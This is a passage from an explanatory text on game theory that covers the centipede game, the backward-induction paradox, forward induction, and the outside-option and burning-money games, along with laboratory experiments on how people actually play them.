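Milchtaich's remedy is to let a solution be a set of strategy profiles that leaves some choices open. A player's strategy can be left out of the set only if one of that player's remaining strategies does at least as well against everything in the set, at each of the player's information sets and under each simplest explanation. In the previous example, the first player ends the game and the second player's response stays open, which is enough of a prediction. In the box game, the seller's only possible payoff is 50 cents. The buyer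 could refuse 40 cents only if he were sure which box held the money, and under this theory he can no longer settle on one such belief.

In Selten's game the remedy fails. Suppose we keep Ann and Bob going across and leave Carol's response open. Bob's plan must then stay open too, because going down gives him 4 if Carol chooses left and 0 if she chooses right, compared with 1 for going across. Ann's choice must then also stay open, because if Carol chooses left, Ann does better going down if Bob would go across, and going across if Bob would go down. Other starting points lead to the same result, so the only solution is the set of all strategy profiles, which gives no prediction.

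Some theorists narrow down beliefs by asking who could have gained from the surprising move. That doesn't help Carol, because Ann and Bob would each get more than 1 by going down if she chose left.

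## The centipede game: what a surprising move says about the player who made it

Carol could not tell whether Ann or Bob had left the expected path. In the centipede game everyone sees every move, so Bob knows that Ann surprised him, and he has to work out how someone who made that move will play next. Robert Rosenthal introduced the game in the 1981 article that also discussed the chain store. Two players take turns, and each can either take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. The name comes from a version with 100 moves, whose tree looks like a centipede.

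The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used a four-move version in an experiment published in 1992. Ann makes moves 1 and 3, and Bob makes moves 2 and 4. The payoffs are in dollars. Each pass doubles both shares and lets the other player take the larger one.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
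| Ann takes at move 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At move 4 Bob would take, because 3.20 is more than 1.60. At move 3 Ann would therefore get 0.80 by passing, so she would take 1.60. At move 2 Bob would get 0.40 by passing, so he would take 0.80. At move 1 Ann would get 0.20 by passing, so she takes 0.40. The players leave with 50 cents between them, although they could have shared 8 dollars.

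Ann takes at once in every Nash equilibrium of this game, but the equilibria differ in how likely Bob would be to pass at move 2. If that probability is x, Ann can pass and then take at move 3, which brings her

0.20(1 − x) + 1.60x = 0.20 + 1.40x.

This is more than 0.40 when x is above 1/7. The threshold is the same for Bob at move 2. If he thinks the probability that Ann will pass at move 3 is above 1/7, he should pass and then take at move 4. The induction therefore fails if Bob, after seeing Ann pass once, thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that she will pass again.

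### The backward induction paradox

Ann takes at move 1 because she predicts that Bob would take at move 2, and he would do so because he would expect her to take at move 3. But he would be making this prediction about someone who has just passed, and according to the induction a rational player does not pass. In a similar game described in *Epistemic Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2012), Bob could think either that Ann doubts his rationality or doubts that he expects her to choose well later, or that she has made a mistake. In both cases the players no longer have common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Yet Ann relied on this assumption to predict what Bob would do.

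In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore argues that Bob should treat the pass as evidence. Leaving the equilibrium path would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore this when deciding how to respond. He concludes that any model of a player must allow for irrational as well as rational behaviour.

Binmore also defends a Nash equilibrium that theorists usually dismiss. In a three-move centipede, the first player takes at once, but the second would pass with probability 1/3 if given the move. This leaves the first player indifferent between taking and passing, so passing would have been equally rational. In McKelvey and Palfrey's game, the corresponding probability is 1/7. He prefers this equilibrium partly because it avoids a sharp break between perfect common knowledge of rationality and a slight doubt about it.

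If Bob would respond to a pass by passing with probability well above 1/7, Ann does better by passing. Her pass is then no longer evidence that she is irrational, and Bob loses his reason for expecting her to pass again. Binmore's equilibrium avoids this problem only because Bob passes just often enough to make Ann indifferent between passing and ending the game.

Philip Reny showed that in all but a small class of games, players cannot have common belief in rationality at every node, because players with that belief would never reach some nodes. Ann may even want to pass to end the common belief, since Bob's confusion could be worth more to her than 40 cents.

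The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri thinks the theory goes wrong by assuming too much. In *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* she argues that common knowledge of rationality makes the theory inconsistent at some point in the tree, and that the induction does not need it. In the four-move game, a few levels of knowledge are enough:

- At move 4, Bob only has to be rational.
- At move 3, Ann has to know that Bob is rational.
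- At move 2, Bob has to know that Ann is rational and that she knows he is.
- At move 1, Ann has to know that Bob knows this.

If the players know no more than that, Bob can make sense of a pass. For all he knows, Ann is unsure what he knows about her and passed in the hope that he would pass too. He still knows that she will take at move 3, so he takes at move 2. But if he also knew that Ann knew what he knew, he could not explain the pass, because it would contradict something he knew. So adding knowledge of rationality makes him less able to respond to a surprise.

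### Two theorems about the same assumption

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Aumann proved that if players have common knowledge of rationality in a game of perfect information, where everyone sees all earlier moves, play follows the backward induction path. He uses a demanding notion, which he calls substantive rationality, that requires a player to choose rationally at each of his nodes, including those he knows play will not reach. Aumann judges the choice at every node by what the player knows before the first move. For example, he judges what Bob would do at move 2 by Bob's initial knowledge that Ann would take at move 3.

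Critics objected that if Ann did pass, there would no longer be the common knowledge on which the argument depends. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, considers the objection unsound but shows that the centipede game does not require the disputed assumption. Material rationality, which covers only the nodes that play reaches, is enough. Suppose that, given what everyone knows at the start, move 3 is the last move that play could reach. If play reaches it, Bob has passed at move 2 knowing that Ann would take at move 3, which gives him 0.40 instead of 0.80. That is irrational at a node that play reached, so move 3 cannot be the last. The same argument excludes moves 2 and 4, so Ann takes at move 1.

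Aumann acknowledges that this works in the centipede game but not in every game of perfect information. He gives the proof in detail because, he says, the area is very tricky and he has made mistakes in it more than once.

Binmore objects that a similar argument never mentions what Ann believes would happen if she passed. If she thought Bob would probably pass too, taking would be a mistake. Aumann's proof excludes this belief only indirectly. A player who takes 0.40 while thinking that she could expect more by passing is irrational, so if we assume that Ann is rational and takes, we have already assumed that she expects Bob to take. The proof gives no reason for Bob to take after a pass, because material rationality does not restrict what he would do at a node that play never reaches.

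Stalnaker reached the opposite conclusion to Aumann in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, using a different three-move game. As Pacuit and Roy describe it, Ann moves first and third, Bob moves second, and either can stop the game.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 0 | 0 |
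| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

Here backward induction leads both players to pass at every move, since each then gets 3. But in Stalnaker's model Ann stops at her first move. The players have common knowledge that she stops, that Bob would stop at move 2, and that Ann would pass at move 3.

Ann is rational to stop and get 2, since she would get 1 if she passed and Bob stopped. She would also be rational at move 3, where passing brings 3 instead of 0. Stopping can be rational for Bob even though he knows Ann would pass at move 3. If he got to move, he would have just seen her give up 2 for a certain 1, and he would think it possible that she would blunder again by stopping at move 3. If he thought this more than 2/3 likely, he would do better to stop and get 1. Both players would therefore choose rationally wherever they had to move, and this is common knowledge, but they end up with 2 each instead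 of 3.

In a 2001 paper, Joseph Halpern explained how both theorems can be correct. The dispute had taken up a two-and-a-half-hour round table at a 1998 conference, according to the abstract of his talk *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2003). Both sides use the sentence "if Bob got to move, he would choose rationally". To evaluate it, Halpern uses a selection function, as in the standard account of counterfactuals, to find the closest state in which play reaches Bob's node. He requires everyone to have the same strategy from that node onwards as in the original state.

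This holds fixed what Ann would do at move 3, but not what Bob believes she would do. In Stalnaker's model, Ann would still pass at move 3, but Bob becomes unsure that she would. Halpern excludes this by requiring that Bob, on reaching his node, consider possible only those ways of continuing the game that he already considered possible. Common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction with this condition but not without it.

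Aumann and Stalnaker therefore disagree about how beliefs may change after a surprise. Stalnaker seems right that rationality alone does not settle this. Bob had been certain of two things about Ann and has just learned that one of them was false, so he can rationally doubt the other. A defender of backward induction has to give a reason why Bob should keep that second belief.

### Expecting rational play from now on

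The usual reason is that a past mistake need not lead to future ones. Suppose players believe at every node only that the others will choose rationally from that point on, and believe that the others believe this too, and so on. A pass at move 1 does not contradict Bob's belief at move 2, which concerns only moves 2, 3 and 4. He still expects Ann to take at move 3, so he takes at move 2. Andrés Perea called this assumption "belief in the opponents' future rationality". Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper defended a similar idea, which the title of their 2009 paper describes as continuing to hope for rationality. Dieter Balkenborg and Eyal Winter had shown in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) that the minimal condition for backward induction in Aumann's framework is that players know the others are rational at later nodes,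 but not necessarily at earlier ones.

Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, define a mistake precisely by separating what a player plans from what she does. In most earlier models, players always do what they plan, so Bob cannot interpret a pass as a slip. Battigalli and De Vito assume that everyone plans optimally given their beliefs and that, whatever has happened so far, each player believes the others will follow their plans from then on. If everyone is certain of both assumptions at every node, certain that the others are certain, and so on, then their plans and beliefs are those of backward induction, provided that no player is indifferent between endings.

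In this theory, when Ann passes, Bob concludes that she planned to take but failed. The assumptions are only about how people think, and Bob sees only what Ann does, so nothing he sees can refute them. This makes the theory consistent, unlike common knowledge of rationality. It also means Bob cannot learn about Ann from her moves, however many times she passes.

Suppose Bob initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Ann always passes, and that otherwise she passes only by mistake, 1 time in 100. After one pass, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she always passes to about 9 per cent. Including the chance of another mistake, the probability that she passes again is about 10 per cent. This is below the 1/7 needed to make passing worthwhile, so Bob should take. In a longer game, a second pass would raise the probability that she always passes to about 91 per cent. Belief in future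 rationality rules out this possibility from the start, so in a game with 100 moves Bob would have to interpret 40 passes in a row as 40 separate mistakes. The assumption is reasonable after a single surprise but hard to defend when the surprises form a pattern.

Bob could also look for a plan that would make the pass sensible. This is the idea behind strong belief in rationality, under which he keeps believing that Ann is rational as long as some rational plan could explain her moves. Strong belief also leads to the backward induction outcome in games like this one, although the players' plans at nodes they never reach can differ from those in backward induction.

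### Certainty only at the start

Elchanan Ben-Porath studied a much weaker assumption in 1997. The players are certain of each other's rationality at the start, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on, but they may believe anything after an event to which they had given probability zero. Ben-Porath proved that players can then use any strategy that survives a single round that deletes every weakly dominated strategy, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones.

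In McKelvey and Palfrey's game, the first step removes only Bob's plan to pass at both his moves, and the second removes only Ann's plan to pass at both of hers. So Ann may pass at move 1 and Bob at move 2, and the game can last until Ann takes at move 3. Even if Bob was certain that Ann would take at once, he can conclude when she passes that she will probably pass again, in which case he should pass too. Ann can rationally pass at move 1 because she foresees that he might think this.

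Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet (2012), in *Strategies and interactive beliefs in dynamic games*, reach a related result with models that, like Bonanno's, contain only moves and beliefs. In these models, a player's strategy is her belief about her own choices. In games with two successive moves, such as Selten's market-entry game, rationality and initial belief in rationality ensure only that play follows the path of some Nash equilibrium. A trader who is certain that she will stay out gives no probability to the chain having to move. She can therefore be certain that the chain will never act irrationally and still believe that it would fight her if she entered. In centipede games with three or more moves, even common belief in rationality at the start does not ensure that the first player takes.

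Bonanno's own models yield backward induction without describing how beliefs change. *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (Bonanno 2018) proves that play follows a Nash equilibrium path if, whenever a player moves, she has no false beliefs, chooses rationally and is certain what would follow each of her options. Backward induction also requires Ann to believe that Bob will meet these conditions if she passes, that he will believe she will meet them if he passes, and so on to the end of the game.

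Nobody revises a belief in these models, because they specify Bob's beliefs at move 2 but none before it. But the models still rely on the assumption that Binmore disputes, since Ann must be certain that Bob, having seen her pass, would correctly expect her to take at move 3.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) instead treats past moves as evidence at every node. In its historical equilibrium, players choose whole plans along with weights that link their later choices to earlier ones. A pass rules out the plans that would have ended the game there, so the players think further passes more likely. In the paper's three-move example, one equilibrium has the first player always pass at the start and the second pass with probability 16/21. Their expected payoffs are 8/3 and 3, whereas the first player would get only 2 by taking at once. In other equilibria, she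 does take at once.

However, in the first of these equilibria the first player passes half the time at the last move, although taking would give her 4 and passing gives her 3. Seven allows this because he evaluates her plan as a whole and does not let her choose again at the end. He therefore rejects the first step of backward induction, which even Binmore keeps in his argument. How often the players pass also depends on the example's assumed upper limit on the weights.

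### What players do

McKelvey and Palfrey had college students play for real money, and no student played the same opponent twice. These are the results of 281 games with the payoffs shown above.

| How the game ended | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Ann took at move 1 | 7% |
| Bob took at move 2 | 36% |
| Ann took at move 3 | 37% |
| Bob took at move 4 | 15% |
| Nobody took | 5% |

When the experimenters quadrupled the payoffs, the share of games that ended at the first move rose to 15 per cent. In a six-move version, the share was below 1 per cent. Across all 662 games, only 37 ended at the first move.

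About four in five of the four-move games ended at moves 1 to 3, as Ben-Porath's assumption allows. The rest are harder to explain by any beliefs about rationality. Bob's choice at move 4 doesn't depend on what he thinks of Ann, because she has no more moves. Yet players who got that far passed about a quarter of the time, out of either generosity or error, giving up 1.60 and raising the other player's payoff from 0.80 to 6.40.

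This also changes what a selfish player should do earlier. If Bob passes at move 4 a quarter of the time, Ann can expect about 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 6.40 = 2.20 by passing at move 3, compared with 1.60 from taking. Bob should pass at move 2 as well, since Ann passed at move 3 in about 35 per cent of the games that got there, well above the threshold of 1/7. Taking at any of the first three moves earned the players less on average than passing, so a selfish player who understood backward induction perfectly and knew how the others played would have passed.

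McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results with a model in which about 5 per cent of players are altruists who always pass. Selfish players then have a reason to pass for a while, just as Kreps and Wilson's weak chain had a reason to fight like a strong one. The model also allows for errors that become rarer with experience. The 5 per cent figure is an estimate within the model, not a direct count of altruists.

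### Chess players

If students pass because they cannot reason backward, people who do so for a living should take at once. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested this in 2009 with highly ranked chess players. In the field, 69 per cent of the first players took at once, including every grandmaster. In the laboratory, students who faced chess players came closer to the equilibrium. Playing against an expert does not make a student better at reasoning backward, so this suggests that the students adjusted to what they expected from their opponents.

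Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff got a very different result in 2011. The chess players in their experiment almost never ended the game on the first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters did. They also had the participants play games called Race to 100, which test backward reasoning more directly. Two players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. If they can add any number from 1 to 10, a player who brings the total to 89 can win, because the opponent must then bring it to between 90 and 99, within reach of 100. The same holds for 78, 67 and so on down to 1, so the first player can win by starting with 1.

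Many of the chess players reasoned backward correctly in these races, but how well they did was not systematically related to how they played the centipede game. The races have one winner and one loser, so players cannot do better by trusting each other, and a player who knows the winning numbers does not need to know what the opponent believes. In the centipede game, an expert who can solve it still has to guess whether the other player is generous, confused or expecting generosity. Levitt and colleagues therefore consider the centipede game ill-suited to testing backward induction. Together, the two studies suggest that chess players differ in what they expect from one another, but they do not show why the grandmasters in one group expected so much less passing than those in the other.

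### Asking players what they believe

Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, tried to separate reasoning from expectations by asking participants for their beliefs. Wang criticises the chess studies for relying on the idea of common knowledge of rationality, which nobody can verify in a group of players. In her experiment, 120 students played 15 rounds of a three-move game, half of them in a version where the total grows:

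| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Second player takes at move 2 | 10 | 40 |
| First player takes at move 3 | 40 | 30 |
| Nobody takes | 25 | 45 |

The other half played a version in which every ending paid 50 points in total. Wang chose the payoffs so that the thresholds for passing were the same in both versions. A first player who cares only about her own points should pass at move 1 if she thinks the second player will pass with probability above 1/3. A second player who cares only about his own points should pass if he thinks she will pass at move 3 with probability above 2/3. Selfish players with the same beliefs would therefore behave identically in the two versions.

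The participants chose their strategies and then forecast each other's choices, with extra points for accuracy. First players guessed whether the second player had passed. Second players gave probabilities for each combination of the first player's choices and guess. If the first player had passed at move 1, second players gave these probabilities again.

In both versions, participants' choices matched their stated beliefs less than 100 per cent of the time, but not significantly less than 80 per cent. The match was closer when the total was constant (p = 0.02 for first players and 0.09 for second players). When the total grew, first players passed more often at move 1 and more often expected the second player to pass, though both differences were only marginally significant. Wang attributes this to players who value a larger total as well as their own points, and to others who know that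 such players exist. A review that Seven cites reports the same pattern across experiments. Players pass most when the total grows and play closest to equilibrium when it is constant.

Wang's measure of rationality has a flaw. A first player who thinks the second player has a 40 per cent chance of passing should pass, because that is above the threshold of a third. But if she has to guess what he did, she should guess that he took, since that is more likely. Wang would count this combination as irrational, although a selfish player who reasons well would choose it. The share of first players who acted sensibly on their beliefs may therefore be higher than the results suggest.

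Second players' answers after seeing a pass come closest to testing what Bob would think. They seldom gave full probability to the explanation that would have made the first player rational, which is that she expected them to pass too and meant to take at move 3. They did so even less often when the total was constant, though this difference may be due to chance (p = 0.09). If it is real, a possible reason is that a pass can look like an attempt to enlarge the total in the growing game but looks more like a blunder in the constant game. A constant total does not remove every concern for the other player, however, and a 2025 choice experiment set out to do that.

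## The outside-option game: reading a surprising move as deliberate

When Ann passed in the centipede game, Bob could treat the move as a mistake and expect her to play sensibly from then on. He could also ask what she was trying to achieve. Forward induction is the second approach, interpreting a surprising move as part of a rational plan whenever such a plan exists. The two readings lead to different results in a short game in which Ann can turn down a safe payoff.

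Ann can stay home, in which case she and Bob get 2 each, or she can set off to meet him. If she sets off, Bob learns this, and each of them then heads north or south without seeing the other's choice. Ann would rather meet in the north, and Bob would rather meet in the south. Ann's payoffs are listed first.

| | Bob goes north | Bob goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes north | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes south | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

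Economists call the meeting game the battle of the sexes, and staying home is Ann's outside option. The meeting game is a subgame with three equilibria. Both can go north, both can go south, or both can choose at random, in which case each gets 3/4 on average. Subgame perfection allows any of these to follow if Ann sets off. In one subgame perfect equilibrium, both would go south if she set off, which would give her 1, so she stays home and gets 2. In another, she sets off and both go north.

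### What setting off reveals

Forward induction rules out the equilibrium in which Ann stays home. If she sets off and goes south, she gets 1 at best, so staying home strictly dominates that plan. Setting off makes sense only if she goes north and thinks Bob will do the same with a probability of at least 2/3. So if Bob thinks she is rational, he concludes that she is heading north, and he goes north too because he gets 1 instead of 0. Ann can work this out in advance, so she sets off and gets 3.

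For Ann to stay home, Bob must be willing to go south if she sets off. He is willing only if he thinks there is at least a 1/4 chance that she is heading south, but no belief about him could justify her setting off and then heading south. A defender of backward induction can reply that she may have set off by mistake. Both going south is still an equilibrium from that point on, so Bob can expect it and still believe that Ann will choose sensibly from now on. Schipper and Zhou (2024) work through a game of this kind in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* and find that belief in future rationality leaves both of Bob's choices open.

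Forward induction also implies that people may play the same subgame differently depending on what came before it. If Bob, rather than Ann, had the option of staying home for 2, his setting off would show that he was heading south, and they would meet there, although the table above would be the same. Balkenborg and Nagel (2015) make this point with their own example in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*. They note that forward induction conflicts with subgame consistency, the principle that identical subgames should have identical solutions. This principle is part of a general theory by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

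### Surviving every tremble

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens brought forward induction into equilibrium theory in 1986. Selten's perfect equilibrium has to survive only one sequence of trembles, or tiny mistakes, and the theorist may choose which. Kohlberg and Mertens looked for sets of equilibria that survive every such sequence. Roughly, a set is stable if the game still has an equilibrium close to the set however small trembles are added, and no smaller set has this property.

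Suppose Ann means to stay home but sets off by mistake, going north with a small probability ε and south with a small probability δ. Bob does better by going north if ε is more than three times δ. Ann would then set off on purpose, so with these trembles there is no equilibrium in which she nearly always stays home. If the two mistakes are equally likely, Bob prefers south and Ann stays home. Her staying home is therefore perfect in Selten's sense but not stable.

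Kohlberg and Mertens also proved that if you delete a strategy that is not a best reply to any equilibrium in a stable set, the set still contains a stable set of the smaller game. They called this result forward induction. In Ann's game, the strategy to delete is setting off and going south. However, they did not define the underlying principle. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) quotes Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson complaining that the literature still had no formal definition in 2008.

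### Burning money

Forward induction has a stranger consequence in a game that Eric van Damme studied in 1989 and Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel in 1992. Ann can no longer stay home, but she can destroy one unit of her own payoff in front of Bob before they choose where to go. Bob now needs a plan for where to go if she does this and if she doesn't.

| | Bob: north either way | Bob: north if she burns, south if not | Bob: south if she burns, north if not | Bob: south either way |
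|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann burns, goes north | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Ann burns, goes south | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Ann doesn't burn, goes north | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann doesn't burn, goes south | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

We can solve the game by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies:

1. Burning and going south never brings Ann more than going south without burning, and it brings her less against three of Bob's four plans. Delete it.
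2. If Ann burns, she must now be heading north. Bob's two plans to go south after burning cost him 1 in that case and gain him nothing otherwise. Delete both.
3. Burning and going north now gives Ann 2 for certain. Going south without burning gives her at most 1. Delete it.
4. Ann must now be heading north whether she burns or not, so Bob has no reason to go south if she doesn't burn. Delete that plan, which leaves him going north either way.
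5. Ann gets 3 without burning and 2 with it. Delete burning.

Ann burns nothing, they meet in the north, and she gets her best outcome. The game would not favour her over Bob if she didn't have the option to burn. Because she could have had a sure 2 by burning, Bob takes her decision not to burn as a sign that she expects 3. The sure 2 has the same effect as staying home did in the earlier game.

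Step 3 depends on what Bob would do if Ann burnt the money, which she never does. If he thought that she had burnt it by mistake and was equally likely to go either way, he would go south, and Ann would no longer be sure of getting 2. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, object that repeated deletion implicitly treats a strategy deleted later as infinitely more likely than one deleted earlier. In some games, though not in this one, the order of deletion also changes the answer.

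The argument also depends on how much Ann can burn. If she could burn only 0.1, burning and going south could still bring her 0.9. No other strategy or random mixture of other strategies would do at least as well in every case, so the argument would fail at step 1.

### Strong belief in rationality

In 2002 Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi formalized the beliefs behind forward induction. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at every information set that does not contradict it. If Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, he is certain of it at the start and stays certain unless she makes a move that no rational plan could explain.

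Under strong belief, Bob uses Ann's past moves to predict what she will do next. Under Ben-Porath's assumption, he may stop believing that she is rational at the first surprise, and under belief in future rationality, he learns nothing from her past moves.

Now suppose that both players are rational, that each strongly believes this, that each strongly believes all of the above, and so on. Battigalli and Siniscalchi showed that the players can then use exactly the extensive-form rationalizable strategies, which David Pearce defined step by step in 1984. The first round keeps every strategy that, for some belief about the others, is a best choice at each point the strategy itself allows play to reach. In each later round, a player who has to move must explain the moves so far by strategies that survived the previous round, if any of them could have led there. If none could, he uses the explanation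 that assumes the most reasoning by the others.

In the outside-option game, the procedure's first round removes Ann's plan to set off and go south, the second removes Bob's plan to go south, and the third removes staying home. In the burning-money game, the procedure removes the same strategies as the five steps above.

### Different plans, same outcome

Forward and backward induction can disagree even when everyone sees every move. The following game has the same form as an example Philip Reny published in 1992. Ann makes moves 1 and 3, and Bob makes moves 2 and 4. At each move, the player can stop the game or pass.

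| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 3 |

By backward induction, Bob would stop at move 4, Ann at move 3 and Bob at move 2, so Ann stops at move 1. If she passes instead and Bob treats this as a mistake, he still expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2 and gets 2.

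If Bob looks for a reason for Ann's pass, he notices that she has just turned down 3. Passing and then stopping at move 3 would give her at most 2, so she can't have planned that. Only the last ending gives her more than 3, so she must mean to pass again in the hope that Bob will pass at move 4. Passing there would be irrational for Bob, but he can explain Ann's pass only by supposing that she expects him to do it. He should therefore pass at move 2 and stop at move 4, which gives him 4.

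Ann still stops at once. If she passed and Bob reasoned this way, she would get 2 by stopping at move 3 and 0 by passing again. So forward and backward induction give Bob different plans for a point that play never reaches, but the outcome is the same.

Battigalli proved in 1997 that in finite games of perfect information without ties, every combination of extensive-form rationalizable strategies leads to the backward induction outcome. A game has no ties if each player strictly ranks all the endings that can follow each of her moves. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, add that if there are ties, forward induction can exclude some backward induction outcomes but never adds new ones. The outside-option game does not have perfect information, because Ann and Bob choose where to go without seeing each other's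 choice, so forward induction can rule out Ann's staying home.

### How much the inference depends on known payoffs

Bob's inference in the outside-option game depends on knowing what Ann wants. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she is unusual and would get 3 from meeting in the south and 1 from meeting in the north. If an ordinary Ann stays home and an unusual one sets off, Bob correctly concludes that she is unusual when she sets off, and he goes south. An ordinary Ann then does best by staying home, so the equilibrium that forward induction had ruled out is possible again.

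Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, prove a more general result by letting players disagree about which payoffs are possible, including about what the others consider possible. Even very slight disagreements can change the predictions of forward induction. One player may have a good reason for a move that the other cannot explain, and the other may then expect anything. Backward induction is robust to such disagreements because players expect sensible choices from now on, whatever has happened. This is a strong advantage, since people rarely know each other's payoffs exactly. But its predictions may be weaker. In the outside-option game, for example, it does not determine whether Ann stays home.

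### Experiments with an outside option

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, had people play the battle of the sexes with and without an outside option. Without the option, players chose the action for their own preferred outcome about two-thirds of the time. If both players choose independently at that rate, they fail to coordinate more than half the time.

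Schipper and Zhou reanalysed data from a game with an outside option, using the last 11 of 22 rounds. First players entered the game and aimed for their preferred outcome 78 per cent of the time and stayed out 20 per cent. When second players got to move, 92 per cent of their choices went along with the first player's preference. This is close to what forward induction predicts.

However, Cooper and colleagues concluded that their experiments gave forward induction only limited support. Offering the outside option to one player also makes that player stand out, and people may simply settle on the outcome that player prefers. They also ran a version where staying out paid less than either way of coordinating, so entering revealed nothing about what the first player would do next. This version helps show how much of the effect comes from singling out one player.

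Balkenborg and Nagel found almost no forward induction in a game that differs from Ann and Bob's mainly in its payoffs. The first player could stay out, which gave her 7 and the second player 4, or enter. If she entered, each player chose an equal or an unequal split. Both got 6 if they both chose the equal split, she got 9 and he got 3 if they both chose the unequal one, and both got nothing if their choices differed. Entering and choosing the equal split brings her at most 6, less than the 7 she gets by staying out. Forward induction therefore predicts that she will enter for the 9 and that the second player will accept 3.

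The 154 students played 50 rounds, changing opponents each time. By Schipper and Zhou's count, first players stayed out 88 per cent of the time and entered to try for the 9 only 2 per cent of the time. In the remaining 10 per cent, they entered and chose the equal split, although staying out strictly dominates that choice for anyone who cares only about her own points. A player who cares about fairness may give up a point to raise the other's payoff from 4 to 6. If so, entering does not show that she is aiming for 9.

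When first players entered, second players chose the unequal split 57 per cent of the time. Entering for the 9 is worthwhile only if that figure is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. At 57 per cent, entering brings 0.57 × 9 = 5.1 on average, so the students who stayed out for 7 were right.

Schipper and Zhou offer an explanation based on limited reasoning. Suppose the simplest players expect their opponent to choose at random, and every other player assumes the opponent reasons at least one step less than they do. In Ann's game, setting off and going north pays 1.5 on average if Bob chooses at random, less than the 2 she gets by staying home, so the simplest Ann stays home. If Bob sees her set off, he can't explain it as the choice of someone who reasons even one step, so he expects her to choose at random and goes south. A more sophisticated Ann expects this and stays home too. If staying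 home paid 1.25, the simplest Ann would set off and go north, and more sophisticated players would end up at the forward induction outcome. Strong belief in rationality predicts that Ann sets off in both cases.

This matches the laboratory results fairly well. In Balkenborg and Nagel's game, staying out paid 7, while entering to try for the 9 paid only 4.5 on average against an opponent who chose at random. In Cooper and colleagues' game, the two payoffs were equal. But Balkenborg and Nagel think fairness mattered too, because expecting random play does not explain why forward induction predicted so well in the battle of the sexes.

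### Experiments on burning money and surprising passes

Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, tested the burning-money game. Players burnt money only about 6 per cent of the time, roughly as the theory predicts, but people who had never thought of burning as a signal would also keep their money. First players had no advantage when players saw the game as a payoff table. They did have one when players saw it as a tree, but they had a similar advantage in a control version where they only chose between two identical copies of the game. That choice can't signal anything, so moving first seems to explain the advantage better than forward induction does.

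The signal may also fail because people doubt that others will understand it. In a 2016 study, Piotr Evdokimov and Aldo Rustichini asked players in an outside-option game how they were reasoning. First players often understood what entering could signal but were not confident that their partner would.

Ghosh and colleagues used games in which players see every move, including one of Reny's form. Fifty students each played 48 games against a computer. In Reny's game, the computer had Ann's role and the student had Bob's. The computer often passed at move 1, and the students knew that it always chose a best reply to some plan they might have. The students passed more often at move 2 in this game than in a version that swapped the computer's payoffs for stopping at moves 1 and 3, as forward induction predicts. In the swapped version, the computer turns down a payoff of 2 at move 1 and can still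 get 3 by stopping at move 3, so its first pass does not show that it will pass again.

The experimenters also included a shortened version of Reny's game that began at the student's first move, so the computer had not turned anything down. Under forward induction, a student should stop in the shortened game and pass in the full one. Only 6 of the 50 students passed more often in the full game, and 24 passed more often in the shortened one. The payoff the computer had given up therefore seems to have mattered little to most of them.

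Ghosh and colleagues think that many students looked ahead instead. These students expected the computer to gamble on getting 4 if it could stop at move 3 for a sure 2, but to stop if it could get a sure 3. One student did describe something like forward induction. After noticing that the computer sometimes seemed to play as if its opponent might not maximise, the student began taking risks in those games and won "a lot more".

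## The beer–quiche game: what an unsent signal would have meant

In the outside-option game, Bob knew what Ann wanted and used her surprising move to predict what she would do next. If he doesn't know what she wants, he can use a surprising move to judge what kind of person she is. In a signalling game, the sender knows something about herself and makes a move, which the receiver sees and responds to. Economists use such games to study why workers get qualifications to show their ability, and why founders keep shares in their firms to reassure investors. Even if nobody sends a particular signal, the equilibrium may depend on what the receiver would conclude from it.

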